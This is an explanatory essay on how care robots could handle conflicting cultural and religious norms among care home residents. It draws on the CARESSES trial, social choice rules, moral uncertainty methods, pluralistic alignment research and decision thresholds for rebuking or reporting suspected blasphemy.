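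So no one of these parties should make the whole decision. The resident's claim is strongest over how the robot speaks to and touches her, other people's over what they have to hear or do, and the institution's over safety. The manufacturer's choices are best treated as defaults that the people in the building can change, apart from a few limits such as the one on recommending violence.

### Servant, nurse or companion

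Proper behaviour also depends on the robot's role. Suppose Mr Patel, who took a religious vow years ago to give up alcohol, asks the robot for a whisky. A good servant would pour it. A nurse would first check whether it was safe with his tablets. A friend might say, "I thought you'd given that up," which would be impertinent from a servant.

Earp and colleagues call the expectations attached to a kind of relationship "relational norms". In their model, people expect each relationship to serve some of four functions, and not to serve others:

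- care, which means helping someone because they need it, without expecting a return
- transaction, in which each side keeps track of what it gives and gets
- hierarchy, in which one person has authority over the other
- mating, which covers sexual and romantic partnership

In this scheme, a servant takes orders and gets paid, a nurse gives care and has a little authority, and a companion gives care as an equal, so the same act can be right in one role and wrong in another. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Earp and three colleagues, 2025) describes how Americans' expectations of different relationships predicted their moral judgements. People thought it worse to refuse a reasonable order where they expected more hierarchy, as between boss and employee, and worse to neglect someone's emotional needs where they expected more care, as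 between friends. These expectations predicted the judgements better than how closely related or socially close the two people were.

The roles vary between cultures and generations. Earp and colleagues suppose that every society needs the four functions but that societies fulfil them differently. Neighbours in a Chinese farming village may look after each other without keeping track of favours, while neighbours in a city block may owe each other very little. Doctors in some countries used to decide for their patients and now more often decide with them. A woman of ninety may have grown up with doctors who decided for her, and may think a robot nurse is unsure of itself if it keeps asking what she would prefer.

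Knowing the robot's role narrows the choice of norms but doesn't settle it. The model describes what people expect, and Earp and colleagues say it doesn't show whether those expectations are good. It comes from research on relationships between people, and the samples they cite were American. They also doubt whether an AI system could ever have legitimate authority over a person. If it can't, a robot acting as a nurse may remind Mr Patel about his tablets but has no authority to forbid the whisky.

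A robot that fills several roles can compromise a resident's privacy. A resident might tell her robot companion that she no longer believes in God, without realising that the same machine writes the nurses' daily notes. Reinecke and Earp point out that respecting privacy requires different things of an AI therapist, an AI partner and an AI work assistant, and that people may reveal too much to a system they regard as a friend.

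### Three hard cases

A man in Bradford has bought a robot to help his mother, who left Pakistan in 1975. One afternoon during Ramadan, his seventeen-year-old daughter asks the robot to play pop songs in the kitchen. Her grandmother likes the songs, but her father wants no music in the house during the fast. A robot that relied on a profile of Pakistani culture might wrongly predict that the grandmother would object.

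Neither a Pakistani profile nor an English one fits this family. In *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri criticise roboticists for mostly treating culture as national culture, which also leaves out refugees and stateless people.

Following the norms of the person being served solves much of the problem, because the robot can speak formally to the grandmother and casually to the girl without wronging either of them. Music in the kitchen is harder because everyone there hears it. The father, as householder, has a reasonable claim to decide what is played there, but a much weaker claim over what his daughter plays through headphones in her bedroom. If the robot applied his rule there too, it would be enforcing his religious practice on someone who is nearly an adult and may not share it. The local community's norms and the law provide little further guidance,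 and the manufacturer could not have foreseen any of these situations.

In the next case, an observant Jewish woman comes to a care home on a Saturday to see an old friend who has no religion. The home has every visitor sign in on the robot's touchscreen, but observant Jews generally don't operate electrical devices on the Sabbath. Her friend, whom the robot serves, has no objection to touchscreens, and neither do the staff, the family or most people in the town. A robot that consulted all of them would still put the visitor in an awkward position, because she is the one it asks to use the screen.

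Her norm should therefore count even though the robot doesn't work for her. Respecting it is almost no trouble for the home. The home needs to know who is in the building in case of fire, but a receptionist can enter her name. The norm binds only her, as she would probably agree, and gives her no reason to expect her friend to turn off the television.

Dementia can lead a person to ask for things that conflict with the norms he has lived by. For example, a Hindu resident with dementia has been a vegetarian for eighty years, but most mornings he sees his neighbour's sausages and cheerfully asks the robot for some. His daughter is horrified, while his son thinks he should have whatever he enjoys.

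Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that people have "critical" interests in living by their own idea of a good life, as well as "experiential" interests in pleasure and comfort. He thought that the convictions people held while competent should govern their care after dementia has left them unable to judge such matters. His view favours the daughter. Rebecca Dresser objected that it neglects the present person, who may no longer understand or care about the convictions of his former self.

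In England and Wales, the answer depends first on whether the man can make the choice himself. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult is presumed able to make a decision until someone shows that he can't, and his capacity is judged separately for each decision. A man who can no longer manage his money may still be able to choose his breakfast, and people without dementia are free to give up vegetarianism. If he can't make the choice, whoever decides for him has to consider his past and present wishes, his beliefs and values, and the views of those who care for him.

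A robot is badly placed to make that judgement, and a simple learning rule would get it wrong. Under the CARESSES rule, a person's own answers override the cultural estimate, so after one breakfast the robot would record that a man eats sausages, despite his eighty years of observance. A robot that never updated its records would keep refusing a man who had truly changed his mind. A robot would do better to pass the request to someone who knows him.

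### The case from nursing, and the charge of stereotyping

Even when everyone agrees that the robot should follow the resident's own norms, it has to find out what they are. Nurses have dealt with a similar problem for decades in their work on cultural competence. The CARESSES protocol uses the nursing scholar Irena Papadopoulos's definition of cultural competence as the ability to respond effectively to people from different cultures and backgrounds.

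Papadopoulos, Sgorbissa and Koulouglioti (2017), in *Caring robots are here to help*, argue that robots need this ability too, because people's culture affects their decisions about their own health. A robot's designer has to decide how it should greet people, whether it should ask direct questions, how close it should come, whether it may touch anyone and which parts of a home it should keep out of. They write that each answer depends on the person's values, beliefs and customs, "refined by personality and experiences". They also cite experiments in which American and Chinese participants solved a task with a robot adviser. Each group trusted the robot more and worked with it more effectively when it followed their own culture's norms.

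Another argument for starting from a cultural guess is that a robot has to stand at some distance and open with some greeting. If its designers ignore culture, it will use whatever distance and greeting seemed natural to them.

One objection is that a guess based on someone's culture is a stereotype. The Conversation gives the example of a robot that chats to an elderly man about the war because he is British, and the CARESSES team built something close to this. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* lists the Second World War, football, Hollywood films and Western music among the topics that the English knowledge base treated as likely to appeal. The residents in the trial were between 65 and 98 years old, so the oldest were young adults during the war, while the youngest were born in the 1950s, after it ended.

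The designers reply that the first guess is meant to be corrected. Papadopoulos and colleagues include this in their definition of a culturally competent robot, which knows a culture's general characteristics but is also "aware that these general characteristics take different forms in different individuals".

This is a good reply where a mistake does little harm, as with a wrong guess about football. But the people who differ most from their group's profile have to do the correcting, and they may already be tired of correcting other people. Some mistakes are also hard to undo. If a woman has secretly left her religion and the robot congratulates her on one of its festivals in front of her family, her correction comes too late. A designer could let the robot guess about music and football, but have it ask about food, touch and prayer.

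### What the CARESSES trial found

The CARESSES team tested its approach in nine care homes in 2019, eight in England and one in Japan, and published the results in 2021. Of the 33 residents who finished, 15 identified with English culture, 15 with Indian culture and 3 with Japanese culture, though the team had hoped for 15 from each.

The researchers randomly assigned the residents to three groups. Twelve had the culturally competent version of Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall. Eleven had the same robot with more limited software, and ten had their usual care without a robot. Those with a robot could use it in six sessions of up to three hours each over two weeks. They talked with it, played games, listened to music and called relatives. They didn't know which version they had.

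The limited robot had no advance information about the resident's culture, so it might greet an English person with a bow and ask whether she enjoyed sumo wrestling. In the second week both versions stored what residents told them about their tastes, but only the competent one used an answer on one subject to improve its guesses about others. The table gives average scores at the start and end of the trial, except for the robots' cultural competence, which residents first rated after one week.

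| Measure | Competent robot | Limited robot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0–100, higher is better) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Loneliness (8–32, lower is better) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Robot's cultural competence (0–28, higher is better) | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | – |

Emotional wellbeing developed significantly better with the competent robot than with usual care (p = .019). If the robot made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about two of every hundred such trials. The difference from usual care was also significant when the researchers combined both robot groups (p = .031). Loneliness did not change significantly in any comparison.

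The wellbeing result is weaker than it sounds. Most of the gap comes from a fall of 15 points among the ten people without a robot, and the rise of 6 points with the competent robot was not significant on its own. The researchers acknowledge that some residents who wanted a robot may have felt let down when their neighbours got one. They also compared these two groups on twelve outcomes and report no correction for multiple comparisons. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, there would be a 46 per cent chance of at least one p-value below .05. These outcomes overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but it is well above 5 per cent.

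The comparison with usual care also doesn't show that cultural competence helped, since any talking machine might improve people's mood for two weeks. Only the comparison between the two robots can isolate the effect of cultural competence, and the researchers found no significant difference there. The result was p = .066 for how far emotional problems limited residents' usual activities. The discussion section gives p = .065 for overall mental health, but a table lists the same figures as the comparison with usual care, so one of the labels must be wrong. Loneliness improved slightly more in the group with the limited robot.

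The residents' own ratings also don't show a clear difference between the robots. They rated the competent one a little over a point higher on the 28-point scale after both one week and two. The researchers report no statistical test of this gap, but the spread of the ratings implies a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between groups this small) of about 1.9 points after one week and 1.5 after two. The researchers state that ratings of the competent robot improved more, but their own totals show a rise of 1.6 points for that robot and 1.8 for the limited one.

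The trial had so few people that it could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had also avoided making the limited robot offensive, for good ethical reasons, which left a smaller difference to detect. The trial therefore offers some evidence that a robot's company helps in the short run, but hardly any about whether cultural knowledge improves that company.

The study provides even less evidence about religious norms. Ten of the 33 residents described themselves as very or extremely religious, and only one of those ten had the competent robot. Thirteen residents were Christian, fourteen were Hindu, and most of the other six had no religion. Everyone used the robot in private, in their own bedroom, so it never had to choose between two people's standards.

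More recent studies have mostly asked people what they think of care robots. Londoño and colleagues surveyed 298 caregivers, who watched short videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, check vital signs and help people walk. On five measures, including usefulness and ethical acceptability, the difference between the American group and the Mexican and Chilean group accounted for no more than 5 per cent of the variation. But when asked about ethical problems, Americans tended to connect fairness with biased algorithms, while Mexicans and Chileans more often connected it with who could afford a robot. Caregivers in both groups doubted that robots suited psychiatric wards, because patients might be frightened if they didn't understand what the robots were. The same concern applies to some people with dementia.

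These robots lift and carry more than they talk, and nobody asked the patients for their views. Zhong and Schmiedel, however, interviewed 23 people connected with a nursing home, including five residents and three relatives, about a robot that would take residents to therapy appointments. For each part of the robot's job, the interviewees chose the three most important values from fourteen cards, such as courtesy, calmness and trust. No card mentioned religion or custom, so these would come up only if an interviewee raised them.

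### How may a robot learn someone's religion or origin?

The CARESSES team asked residents which culture they primarily identified with. Asking is the best method available, since it lets a woman from Pakistan answer "English." But the word "primarily" allows only one answer, and she might prefer to give two. Relatives and care records can fill gaps, though their information may be ten years out of date.

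A robot can also guess from names, accents, clothes or habits. Such guesses are often wrong, even when the clue seems strong. Suppose that 10 per cent of residents in a large group of care homes are Muslim, and that 95 per cent of Muslims and 20 per cent of the others decline bacon. Out of every 1,000 residents, 95 Muslims and 180 others decline it. A robot that concludes a resident is Muslim because she declines bacon will be wrong about two times in three. When it is right, it has worked out something she may have chosen not to tell anyone.

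Data-protection law in the European Union and Britain gives special protection to information about religious belief and ethnic origin. A company or care home needs a specific legal ground to use it, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about sexual orientation, that this protection also covers information that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. On that reasoning, a record that a resident declines bacon could count as religious data once someone uses it to infer the resident's faith.

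Losing privacy can seriously harm some people. A resident who has stopped believing may not want her children to know, and in a country that punishes apostasy, a record of missed prayers could endanger her. Zhong and Schmiedel note that residents may also accidentally disclose information about their relatives, who never agreed to talk to a robot. In the CARESSES trial, researchers watched and listened to every session for safety, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced what residents said.

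The robot can often follow requests such as "no pork", "please don't shake hands" and "not between one and half past" without knowing the resident's religion. Similarly, the care home that lets every visitor choose between the touchscreen and the receptionist doesn't need to know who is Jewish. But a robot that doesn't know a resident's religion can't guess one norm from another, so a man who has asked for no pork may have to mention separately that he doesn't want sherry in his trifle. The CARESSES trial did not show that residents were better off with a robot that made such connections. A resident who wants the robot to make them can still tell it her religion.

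## What should a machine do when two standards conflict?

A robot can follow "no pork" for one resident and "please don't shake hands" for another, because each request concerns only the person who made it. But everyone in the lounge hears the comedy, so the robot may be unable to satisfy them all even if it knows exactly what each resident wants.

Suppose five residents are in the lounge: the man who asked for the comedy, two friends who want to watch it with him, a Christian resident and Mrs Khan. The robot can play the film now, not play it, or play it at 9 p.m., when the three fans would rather be in bed and the other two would have to leave the lounge early. A carer asks each resident to rate the burden of each option from 0 (none) to 10 (unbearable). None of the options crosses a limit that should hold everywhere, so the decision depends on how the carer weighs the ratings.

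| Option | Man who asked | First friend | Second friend | Christian resident | Mrs Khan | Total | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play it now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| Do not play it | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 5 |
| Play it later | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 3 |

### Four rules, three answers

With a fixed order of priority, the robot carer would hardly need the numbers. The robot doesn't play the film if the home's manager has ranked religious objections above entertainment, and plays it now if she has put residents' requests first. Staff can easily predict the result of such a rule, but the rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. If religious objections come first, one with a burden of 1 would stop a film that someone else had looked forward to all year. That order also gives people a reason to call their dislikes religious.

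In a majority vote, each resident picks the option that burdens them least. Three want the film now and two don't want it at all, so the robot plays it now. The vote counts only which option each person prefers, so the result would be the same if the two objectors had given burdens of 1 instead of 7 and 9. Over ten such afternoons, the objectors would bear a total of 160 points of burden and the fans none.

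If the carer wants the least total burden, the robot does not play the film, because that option has the lowest total, 13. If she wants the least burden on the worst-off person, the robot plays it later, because then nobody's burden is above 3.

There are also rules in between. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, use a formula from welfare economics with an adjustable aversion to inequality, α. If sᵢ is person i's satisfaction and n is the number of people, the group's welfare is

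w = ((1/n) Σ sᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

At α = 0, this is the ordinary average. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the average is instead the nth root of the product of the n scores. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score counts. If satisfaction in the lounge is 10 minus the burden, the ordinary averages are 6.8 for playing the film now, 7.4 for not playing it and 7.0 for playing it later. Not playing it scores highest until α reaches about 1.3, after which playing it later is best. The carer can't determine which α to use from the residents' answers.

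### What does a 9 mean?

Adding up burdens assumes that a point means the same for everyone. It also assumes that small burdens can outweigh a large one, so ten mildly disappointed people, at 1 point each, count for more than Mrs Khan's 9. The worst-off rule doesn't add burdens, but it still assumes that her 9 is worse than the man's 5, which may be wrong if he is a stoic who never rates anything above 5. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the values people report may not be comparable.

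The carer could rescale each person's answers so that their worst option counts as 10 and their best as 0. The totals are then 20 for playing the film now, 30 for not playing it and about 29 for playing it later, so a robot following the least-total rule would now play the film at once. Rescaling removes the advantage of people who give high numbers for everything, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, and Mrs Khan may care more.

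Exaggeration can change the result too. Under the least-total rule, the man could claim a burden of 9 for missing the film and 5 for waiting, instead of 5 and 3. The totals for not playing it and for playing it later would both rise to 17, so the robot would play it now, for a total of 16. Under the worst-off rule, Mrs Khan could claim a burden of 6 for the late showing. Not playing the film would then have the lowest worst burden, the man's 5, so the robot would not play it. She might not be lying, since few people could say whether an evening away from the lounge is a 3 or a 6.

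A right of veto has a similar effect. If anyone can block any showing, Mrs Khan can block playing the film now and playing it later, and the lounge stays quiet, which is the default when nobody agrees. An unlimited veto therefore favours whoever likes the default. If each side could veto only one option, the fans would veto not playing the film, the other two would veto playing it now, and the robot would play it later.

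### Bargaining, asking and moving apart

The residents could also bargain, but what they agree to depends on what happens if they don't agree. Mrs Khan has no reason to accept a late showing if the default is silence, and the fans have no reason to wait if the default is playing the film now. Suppose the carer says she will toss a coin between those two outcomes if they can't agree. The fans would then expect average burdens of 2.5, 2 and 2, so they would still refuse to wait, because waiting is a burden of 3 for each of them. The other two would have to offer something more, such as letting the fans choose Sunday's film. Bargaining also favours people who are patient, confident and good at arguing, and some care home residents are none of these.

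Asking people why they object can change the numbers. The Christian resident may say he minds only one scene, in which an actor mocks the crucifixion. If the robot skips that scene and his burden falls from 7 to 2, playing the film has a total burden of 11, the lowest total of the options. Mrs Khan's burden is still 9. The carer should ask in private, because a resident who is asked in front of three eager neighbours may say she doesn't mind even if she does.

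The best solution is often an option that wasn't on the list. If the man has a television in his room, the three friends could watch there. The burdens might then be 1, 2 and 2 for the fans, 0 for the Christian resident and 2 for Mrs Khan, who still dislikes knowing that someone is watching it. The total is 7 and the worst burden is 2, both lower than for any of the original options. A majority would still vote for the lounge, because the fans' burdens there are 0.

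Separating people doesn't always work. A room has one temperature, and someone either says grace aloud at a shared table or doesn't. If the robot always sends the same residents to their bedrooms, the lounge gradually comes to belong to the others.

### Is there a fair way to choose the rule?

When two standards conflict, someone has to choose between them. The philosopher Iason Gabriel discusses this difficulty for AI in general in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even someone who had found the true theory, he writes, could not convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people. He considers three approaches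 to finding fair principles, the first two from John Rawls.

An overlapping consensus is an agreement on principles that people support for different reasons. The residents might all accept that nobody should start a film in the lounge without asking who is there. Mrs Khan may see this as a duty to neighbours, the Christian resident as loving others as himself, and the man as ordinary good manners. Gabriel thinks human rights are the best candidate for such a consensus worldwide, but he warns that talk of a consensus on AI may be premature. He cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what the principles meant, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. The residents could likewise all agree to "show respect" and still disagree about whether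 the comedy is disrespectful.

In the second approach, people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Suppose each resident had an equal chance of being any of the five. The average burden would be 3.2 if the robot played the film now, 2.6 if it didn't play it and 3 if it played it later. Someone who cared only about the average would choose not to have it played, while a cautious person might prefer to have it played later, accepting a certain 3 to avoid the risk of a 5. The veil stops the man from favouring himself, but it doesn't settle whether to use the least-total rule or the worst-off rule. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil might want AI to do the most for those who are worst off.

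The third approach is to combine people's views by a fair method, which is the subject of social choice theory. Gabriel points out that the theory has many impossibility results. Majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one resident prefers now to later and later to never, another prefers later to never and never to now, and a third prefers never to now and now to later. Two out of three then prefer now to later, two prefer later to never, and two prefer never to now. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking avoids every such problem while meeting a few mild conditions. Gabriel doesn't conclude that voting is pointless. People who have discussed and voted on a rule have a reason to accept it that they would lack if an engineer had chosen it.

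So the residents could reasonably choose their own rule before anyone asks for a film, when they don't yet know who it will benefit. They might agree to vote on trivial matters, protect the worst-off person when someone's religion is at stake, and review the rule each year.

### When the manager doubts her own view

Suppose the manager who writes the robot's rules is unsure what is right. She is 60 per cent confident in a liberal view, on which adults should be free to watch what they like, and 40 per cent confident in a reverent view, on which it is seriously wrong to mock something in front of people who hold it sacred. She scores each option under each view, then weights the scores by her confidence in that view.

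| Option | Liberal view (60%) | Reverent view (40%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play it now | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Do not play it | 5 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Play it later | 8 | 7 | 7.6 |

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that people should choose the option with the highest weighted score whenever they can calculate one. They reject two other rules, "My Favorite Theory" (follow the view you find most likely) and "My Favorite Option" (do what is most likely to be right). Under either rule, the manager would play the film now, even though the reverent view rates that as the worst option and the liberal view rates playing it later as nearly as good.

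The calculation assumes that a point on one view is worth a point on the other. If the manager decided that the stakes were ten times as high on the reverent view, not playing the film would win easily. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, treat moral views rather like voters and choose the method according to how much information the views provide. If each view only ranks the options, they use the Borda count, which gives an option a point for every option ranked below it. Weighting these points by the manager's confidence gives 1.2 for playing the film now, 1.0 for playing it later and 0.8 for not playing it. If the views provide scores but no common unit, they use variance voting, which rescales the scores so that every view's scores have the same spread. This roughly halves the reverent view's scores here, and playing the film later narrowly wins, with 6.2 against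 6.0 for playing it now.

An unlikely view can dominate the weighted score if its stakes are enormous. For example, if the manager thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an irreverent film will bring eternal punishment on the whole home, that possibility can outweigh everything else. MacAskill and colleagues call this problem fanaticism.

These methods help one person act on her doubts, but they don't resolve disagreements between people. The manager's 40 per cent happens to match the share of objectors in the lounge, but it would stay the same if both objectors moved out. Gabriel objects that someone who uses a related method still has to justify the result to people who hold different views with equally good reason.

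### Answering a question and performing an act

A chatbot has a way out that the robot lacks, because it can describe several views in one answer. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- An "Overton pluralistic" model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
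- A "steerably pluralistic" model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone has chosen for it.
- A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

If someone asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to joke about God, an Overton answer, which covers the range of reasonable views, usually suits best because it can explain why a devout Muslim, a liberal Christian and an atheist might disagree. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance. A steerable answer suits a user who asks what a Catholic priest would say. A distributional model is useful to researchers who want to simulate a survey, but a single user would get only one view, chosen effectively at random.

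The robot can explain the residents' views, but it must still either play the film or not. If it copied the spread of opinion in the lounge, it would play the film on three afternoons out of five, chosen at random, and Mrs Khan would bear the full burden of 9 on each of them. Sorensen and colleagues say that this randomness is unwelcome where a system's behaviour needs tight control. Steering produces a definite act, but someone must first choose whose perspective the robot should adopt, which raises the question of authority again. The spread of opinion is still useful for predicting how many people will object. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, accept that combining judgements into one can be useful when a system must choose an action, but insist that this differs from representing people's disagreements.

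Even in conversation, models leave out many views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of 1,208 Americans for their opinions on 60 political and other value-laden questions, and had them rate how well eight models' answers represented their perspective. Depending on the model, answers represented an average of 35% to 41% of the distinct viewpoints. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with claims people made in real discussions, and reports that models cover fewer views when they have information about the user's beliefs. A care robot with information about a resident's religion might therefore be less likely to tell her about her neighbours' views.

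These scores also don't show whether a model covers the disagreements within a religion. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works, and none of the 29 that met their stricter criteria tested whether a model presents the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

### The voting rule inside a language model

The robot's language model already reflects a way of settling disagreements. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then use these choices to train a second model to score answers, and adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible scoring model, the scores rank answers exactly as a Borda count would, by the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer to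 a randomly chosen alternative. The method tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate.

In the lounge, playing the film immediately beats each alternative by three votes to two, so its Borda score is 60 per cent. Playing it at nine scores 50 per cent and not playing it scores 40. If someone adds a showing at a quarter past nine, which all five residents like slightly less than the one at nine, the nine o'clock showing beats it unanimously. The nine o'clock score rises to 67 per cent, ahead of playing the film immediately, even though nobody has changed their mind about the first three options. Halpern and colleagues regard this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a particular danger for language models, which can easily produce many versions of the same answer.

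Developers often take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training. That leads to a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. Under this rule, the extra showing would make no difference. The choice between the two rules can decide whose view prevails, even though it can look like a technical detail.

### Predicting a jury

Jury learning requires a moderator to state whose judgments count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people for toxicity from 0 to 4. The system predicts how each of about 17,000 raters would judge a new comment, rather than predicting one combined rating. A moderator then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws twelve raters who fit that description, averages their predicted ratings,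 and takes the median of these averages as the verdict. The moderator can change the jury with the subject, for example by having members of religious groups judge comments about religion.

Jury learning's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given only each rater's group memberships was off by 0.81, so most of the gain came from information about individuals. The improvement was largest where the standard classifier had done worst. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 points to 0.65. When Gordon and colleagues used juries designed by 16 online moderators, about 14 per cent of the verdicts changed, mostly on comments that people disagreed about more than usual.

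When a care home can't ask everyone, it could use the same idea and predict the reaction of each person in the room. But averaging the predictions amounts to the least-total rule, and counting them as votes amounts to majority rule, so the home would still have to choose a rule. Whoever picks the jurors can also leave people out. Gordon and colleagues point out that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. As they also point out, their simulated jurors never discuss a case the way real ones do, so Mrs Khan's could not persuade anybody.

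Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tested a successor on five datasets covering toxicity, offensiveness, politeness, safety and doctor-patient conversations. Their system uses each rater's demographic details to help choose which of several smaller networks makes the prediction. On the toxicity data, it was more accurate than jury learning for every demographic group. It did worse on the safety data, where demographic differences explained little and an ordinary language model did best.

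A test of how well a model matches people's ratings can favour the majority. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulates a test of whether a model could replace one of ten human raters, split into a larger and a smaller group. A model that followed the larger group could pass even when its ratings were somewhat noisier than a human's. When the larger group dominated, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if its ratings were less noisy than the humans', because they differed from most of theirs. A home that chose its robot's model by such a test could reject the model that best matched Mrs Khan's judgements.

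## What should a machine do when it thinks a norm has been broken?

The residents of a care home can agree on rules about films in advance, but remarks come without warning. One afternoon Mrs Khan is praying in the lounge when the man who likes the comedy says, "God must be asleep." The robot's software classifies this as a probable insult to her religion. That may be wrong, because he might be grieving rather than mocking. Staying silent is also a response, so the robot has to choose one while his meaning is still unclear.

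### From silence to a report

The robot has roughly six options, and each can do harm.

| Response | If the remark was innocent | If it was an insult |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | No harm | Mrs Khan may take the silence for approval |
| A question ("What did you mean?") | The man has to explain himself in front of others | He may repeat the insult |
| A change of subject | A grieving man loses a listener | The insult goes unanswered |
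| Refusal to take part | He doesn't get harmless help | The insult stands, but the robot adds nothing to it |
| A rebuke | The robot humiliates him for nothing | He may dig in, and people who missed the remark now hear about it |
| A report to someone else | He faces an accusation he may never get to answer | The punishment may be far worse than the insult |

The robot can refuse only if someone has asked it to do something, such as repeat the joke to a friend who is hard of hearing.

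A machine can imply approval by asking the wrong question, even though a question may seem the safest response. *Agency and Influence* (Jackson, 2022) describes an experiment in which 80 Americans watched one of two videos. In both, an office worker tells a Pepper robot that he deserves a bonus and asks it to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it replies that it cannot steal either because stealing is forbidden. People who saw Pepper ask about the colour thought it more permissible for the robot to steal the box, and were much more inclined to think that the robot would find this permissible too.

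That comparison can't show whether the question weakened people's objection to theft or the refusal strengthened it. In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, Zhu, Williams and Jackson summarise an earlier study which suggests that the question accounts for some of the difference. People imagined telling a robot to destroy a computer, and the robot asked only which computer they meant. Afterwards they thought the act more permissible than before. So the robot in the lounge could ask the man what he meant, but it shouldn't ask whether he wants his joke repeated to the whole room or only to his friends.

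### How sure does the robot need to be?

Let p be the probability that the remark broke a norm. Suppose that a false accusation costs F, a missed breach costs M, and the robot's correct decisions cost nothing. If the robot speaks up, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it stays silent, the expected cost is pM. Speaking up is better when

pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

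If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a missed violation, the robot should accuse someone only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. A quiet question does less harm when it is mistaken. If a mistaken question does only as much harm as a missed violation, the robot should ask when it is more than 50 per cent sure. So the same robot could reasonably ask a question at 60 per cent and keep its rebukes for cases above 90. Somebody has to decide how harmful each mistake is, and Mrs Khan might rate a missed violation as much more harmful than the man would.

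The formula also holds only if speaking up repairs all the harm of a real breach, which a rebuke rarely does. If some harm C remains even after a justified rebuke, the threshold rises to F / (F + M − C). If half the harm remains, the threshold is 9/9.5, or about 95 per cent. If a justified rebuke leaves people as badly off as silence would, C equals M, and no degree of certainty is enough. Zhu and colleagues propose a similar rule, "Blame only if it helps", in their discussion of robots' rebukes from the standpoint of Confucian ethics.

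### Why most alarms would be false

Even if a detector sounds accurate, far fewer than 90 per cent of its alarms may be right, because most remarks break no norm. Suppose that 1 per cent of remarks in the lounge are breaches, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of these and clears 95 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 remarks, 100 are breaches and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 innocent remarks, which is 495. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are right, or about 15 per cent.

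If a false accusation counts as 9 units of harm and a missed breach as 1, a robot that rebuked someone at every alarm would cause 4,465 units of harm, from 495 false accusations and 10 missed breaches. A robot that never said anything would cause 100, all from missed breaches.

To make 90 per cent of its alarms correct while still catching 90 breaches, the detector could raise only 10 false alarms, so it would have to leave about 99.9 per cent of innocent remarks unflagged. The designer could add a second, equally good detector and act only when both flag a remark. If their errors were independent, about 77 per cent of the joint alarms would be correct, which is still too few. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, since language models tend to misjudge the same scenarios.

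Information about the situation helps more. Suppose that half of all remarks about God made with a smirk to a person at prayer are insults. In that situation, about 95 per cent of the original detector's alarms would be right. But a designer could misuse this method by giving residents without a religion a higher starting probability, and the robot would then accuse them sooner than others for the same words.

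### Why a report of blasphemy is different

A ratio of 9 to 1 is far too low for an accusation that could get someone killed. In 2017 a mob of students in Mardan, Pakistan, killed Mashal Khan, a fellow student, after rumours that he had posted blasphemous material online. Official investigators found no evidence that he had. Asia Bibi, a Christian farm worker, spent almost eight years under a death sentence before Pakistan's Supreme Court acquitted her in 2018. Her case began with a quarrel among women picking fruit over whether she could share their drinking water.

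If a false report does 10,000 times as much harm as a missed insult, the robot should report only when it is at least 99.99 per cent sure. No detector of religious insult is nearly that reliable. Better detectors wouldn't solve the problem, because a correct report exposes the speaker to the same mob or court as a false one. That harm is greater than the harm of the insult, so by the formula above the robot should not report the speaker, however sure it is.

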